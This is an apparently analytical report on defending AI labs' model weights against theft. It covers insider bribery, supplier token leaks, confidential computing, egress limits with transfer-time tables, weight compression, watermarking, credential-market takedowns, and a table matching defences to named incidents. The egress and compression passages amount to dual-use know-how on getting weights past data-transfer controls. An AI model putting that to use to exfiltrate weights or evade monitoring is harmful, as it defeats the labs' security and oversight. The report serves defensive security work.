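Public evidence on employee reporting mostly concerns suspicious emails. In data from Hydari and colleagues, employees who had reported one fake phishing email reported the next in 43% of cases, compared with 4% for those who hadn't. Some of this gap surely comes from differences between the employees, and ignoring a bribe is very different from ignoring an email. Still, given the 4% figure, reporting rates may be very low unless a company works to raise them.

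Financial help for staff in trouble goes to the employees a recruiter would most like to find. In the bribe calculation for lab engineers, urgent debts cut the smallest payment an engineer would accept from $3.2 million to about $1.05 million. A low-interest loan of $100,000 could remove much of that pressure and would cost a lab almost nothing if the employee repaid it. But the people who need help most won't ask for it if asking means losing access to interesting work, so the security team should probably not run the scheme.

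### Limiting what a supplier can reach

A lab can limit what a breach at one of its suppliers would expose, even if it can't make the supplier honest or careful. The 119 working GitHub tokens in Demir and colleagues' study gave access to 9,720 code repositories, 4,270 of them private. One token alone gave access to 3,496 repositories. If each token had been restricted to a single repository, a thief with all 119 could have reached at most 119 repositories.

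Narrow permissions also reduce the harm from apps like Drift. A chat tool that needs customers' names and email addresses has no obvious need to export every support case. But somebody has to find out what each app needs and adjust its permissions when the app changes. Many companies skip this work and approve whatever the supplier asks for.

Pinning software versions would have protected LiteLLM's users from the two malicious releases, as it protected LiteLLM's own Docker image. Waiting a day before updating would also have worked, because the malicious releases were online for about three hours. However, a pinned version keeps its security flaws. A sensible compromise is to wait a few days before installing routine updates and to install urgent security fixes immediately after checking them.

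Contractors need the same rules as employees with equivalent access. Thiergart and colleagues would go further in the most sensitive rooms by requiring a cleared employee to escort every vendor at all times. Their draft would also make suppliers pass security requirements on to their own subcontractors. Applying a lab's own login rules, logging and per-model permissions to outside evaluators would probably have prevented the forum group from accessing Claude Mythos Preview, whichever account of the incident is right.

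Most companies instead send suppliers a questionnaire or ask for a security certificate. These can screen out very careless suppliers, but they don't restrict what a supplier's staff or software can do. They can also be wrong even when everyone is honest. When Demir and colleagues told a firmware developer about a leaked GitHub token, the developer answered that the token could only read public code, which is what a questionnaire would have recorded. After checking, the developer admitted that the token had full access.

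A lab can test a permission itself by trying to use it. It can also keep suppliers' tools on a network with no connection to the weights, which makes suppliers' answers to security questionnaires much less important.

### Keeping the weights in one place

Storing weights centrally reduces the number of places a thief can copy them from. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart says that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their laptops, but expects labs to move to storing them only in data centres. An infostealer on such a laptop could reach the weights directly, and the data centre's security measures would not stop it.

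The restricted interfaces of SL3 let researchers experiment on a model without reading its files. The draft SL5 standard is stricter. It keeps weights in small isolated networks called weight enclaves, where only software that has passed tests and been cryptographically signed can run. Researchers could not run commands interactively there, as they normally do, which would slow their work. The draft allows more freedom outside the enclaves, including for experiments that AI models write and run themselves.

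Confidential computing protects weights from people who control the machines, such as a cloud provider's staff. The weights stay encrypted in storage and on the way to the chip, and only the chip can decrypt them. Before receiving the key, the chip proves which software it is running. A bribed technician who copied a disk would get only encrypted data.

Current products don't fully deliver this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on a separate processor to isolate their memory, and manufacturers don't claim that their hardware resists physical attacks. Existing systems also can't stop someone from combining several permitted operations in a way that leaks the weights. Better chips will take years to develop, so labs would have to ask manufacturers for these features well before they need them.

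### Egress limits

An egress limit works however the thief gets in. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network. Anthropic is among the companies that use such limits, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

Two terabytes take about 2.3 days to transfer at 10 megabytes per second and 23 days at 1 megabyte per second. Compression shortens both times considerably.

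| Size of the copy | At 10 MB per second | At 1 MB per second | At 0.1 MB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 terabytes, uncompressed | 2.3 days | 23 days | 231 days |
| 500 gigabytes, compressed 4 times | 14 hours | 5.8 days | 58 days |
| 125 gigabytes, compressed 16 times | 3.5 hours | 1.4 days | 14 days |

Labs already compress models two to four times to run them more cheaply, so the second row is realistic. The third is less certain. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights about 16 times. After some retraining, it scored 54.9% on a standard knowledge test, compared with 56.5% for the original. A model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at roughly tenfold compression, although the researchers retrained it on far less data. They also found signs that larger models may compress better,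 but did not test whether those models would still work well.

Lowering the transfer speed only gives the security team more time to notice a theft. If the team has a 5% chance of spotting the transfer each day, it will catch a 23-day theft about 69% of the time, but a 1.4-day theft only about 7% of the time. xAI took 17 days to discover the copying it alleges, which would have been soon enough to catch some of the transfers in the table but far too late for others. A limit on total data transferred is safer than a limit on speed, because the connection closes when the allowance runs out.

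### Leaving room for legitimate traffic

A lab can't set the limit on outgoing data below what its customers need. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. With 100 million users, that is 3 terabytes a day, or 35 megabytes per second. If one limit covered the whole service, a thief able to use all of it could take two terabytes in about 16 hours.

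Spreading the service over many sites, each with its own transfer limit, makes copying the model from any one site much slower. With 100 sites limited to 0.35 megabytes per second each, it would take about 67 days. A thief who had broken into all of them could still copy a different part from each, so the sites should not share logins or administrators.

Images and video take up much more data than text. By the same assumptions, adding one image per user per day would increase the traffic about 51 times. Brown and colleagues suggest producing the final images, sound or video on separate machines, so that the machines holding the language model's weights only have to send out text. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* adds that text compresses much better than weights do. If the lab compresses every answer before sending it, it can lower the limit on outgoing data without inconveniencing customers,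 while a thief would gain little from compressing the weights.

A lab can also make it harder to hide pieces of the weights in ordinary traffic by checking outgoing messages. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends allowing a message out only in response to an incoming request, and describes ways to check that the model would plausibly have given that answer.

A limit on data transfers is harder to apply to research than to customer service, because labs may train one model at several sites that constantly exchange huge amounts of data. The draft SL5 standard would build the limit into the hardware, so it would hold even if an attacker controlled the software. Labs would have to move larger amounts of data on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this might make training across several sites impossible, and present whether it would as an open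 question.

### Theft by hand

A two-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and limits on network egress don't apply to it. Brown and colleagues exclude theft by this route from their analysis. A thief would have to connect the drive to a machine with readable weights and carry it out, so the relevant defenses are disabled ports, searches at the exit, and a rule that nobody enters alone. The draft SL5 standard requires two authorized people to be present at all times. If a lab moves weights on encrypted drives, it should ensure the courier can't also get the key.

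Watermarks can help trace a model after it is stolen. Brown and colleagues hid a code in a model's weights to record where and when that copy was made. The code survived further training, and adding it took a tenth of a second. A watermark may deter insiders who know that a leaked copy would be traced to them, but it would do little to deter a state that keeps the model secret. The researchers did not test whether a determined thief could remove the code.

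None of this protects what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, which an employee can pass on in conversation.

### What takedowns achieve

Police can also target the market itself. The best measurements of how well this works come from a different trade, websites that sell attacks to knock other sites offline. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied two waves of seizures. In December 2022, police seized 49 web addresses belonging to the 48 largest of these services. More than half of the sites returned, after a median of one day.

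The seizures reduced the number of visitors to the returning sites by 80 to 90%. They also reduced the number of attacks worldwide by 20 to 40%, but for no more than about six weeks. A second wave of seizures in May 2023 had little effect on the number of attacks. Discussions among users suggest that the operations had a cumulative effect, since some people came to see the trade as riskier and some operators quit.

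Markets for network access may respond differently. Brokers depend on their reputations, which take longer to rebuild than a website, so losing a forum could hurt them more. But brokers who know their customers can continue in private messages, and people who live off crime are probably harder to deter than teenagers who rent attacks to win online games. LockBit came back, but with mostly inexperienced affiliates, which fits both views.

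The takedown of a credential market helps a lab most if police find the lab's stolen logins on the seized servers and warn the lab in time to cancel them. Relying on takedowns to stop a state from buying access would be unwise, because a state needs only one willing seller.

### Measures against the cases

The second column of this table summarises the evidence for each measure. The last two are judgements about what would have happened, since nobody can rerun an incident with different defences.

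| Measure | Evidence that it works | Judgement: would have stopped or limited | Judgement: would have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware security keys | Strong for second factors in general, but Meyer and colleagues did not test these keys separately | Stopped the approval requests to Tidy's phone | Coinbase, Drift |
| Device-bound sessions | Google reports less theft, without a figure | Limited the use of any session tokens from CrowdStrike's insider | Drift, Storm-2139 |
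| Phishing training | Randomised trials show a very small benefit | None clearly | Nearly all |
| Scanning for keys and cancelling them | Good data on how slowly owners act, little on thefts prevented | Limited Storm-2139 | Coinbase, Cathedral |
| Short-lived credentials with narrow permissions | Demir and colleagues show how far broad keys reach | Limited Drift and LiteLLM | Coinbase |
| Two-party approval for copying weights | Reasoning only | None, because no known case got that far | Coinbase, Ding, Li |
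| Monitoring of staff | Individual cases, with many false alarms likely | Limited Ding, if Google had checked its logs sooner | Mythos, where the access belonged to a contractor |
| Safe reporting and rewards | Very little | Limited Coinbase, if an agent had reported an offer early | Ding, Li |
| Pinned software versions | LiteLLM's pinned Docker image escaped the malware | Stopped LiteLLM's malware, and so perhaps the Mercor breach | Drift, Mythos |
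| Equal rules for contractors | Reasoning only | Probably stopped the use of Mythos | LiteLLM |
| Separation of business and weight systems | Weak, since Cathedral may not have tested it | Limited Cathedral | Mythos, Ding |
| Egress limits | Sound arithmetic, no public test against a real attacker | Limited Mercor's loss, if it really was four terabytes | Ding, Li, the recorder at OpenAI |
| Takedowns | Short-lived effects in another market | Limited Storm-2139 for a while | Ding, Cathedral |
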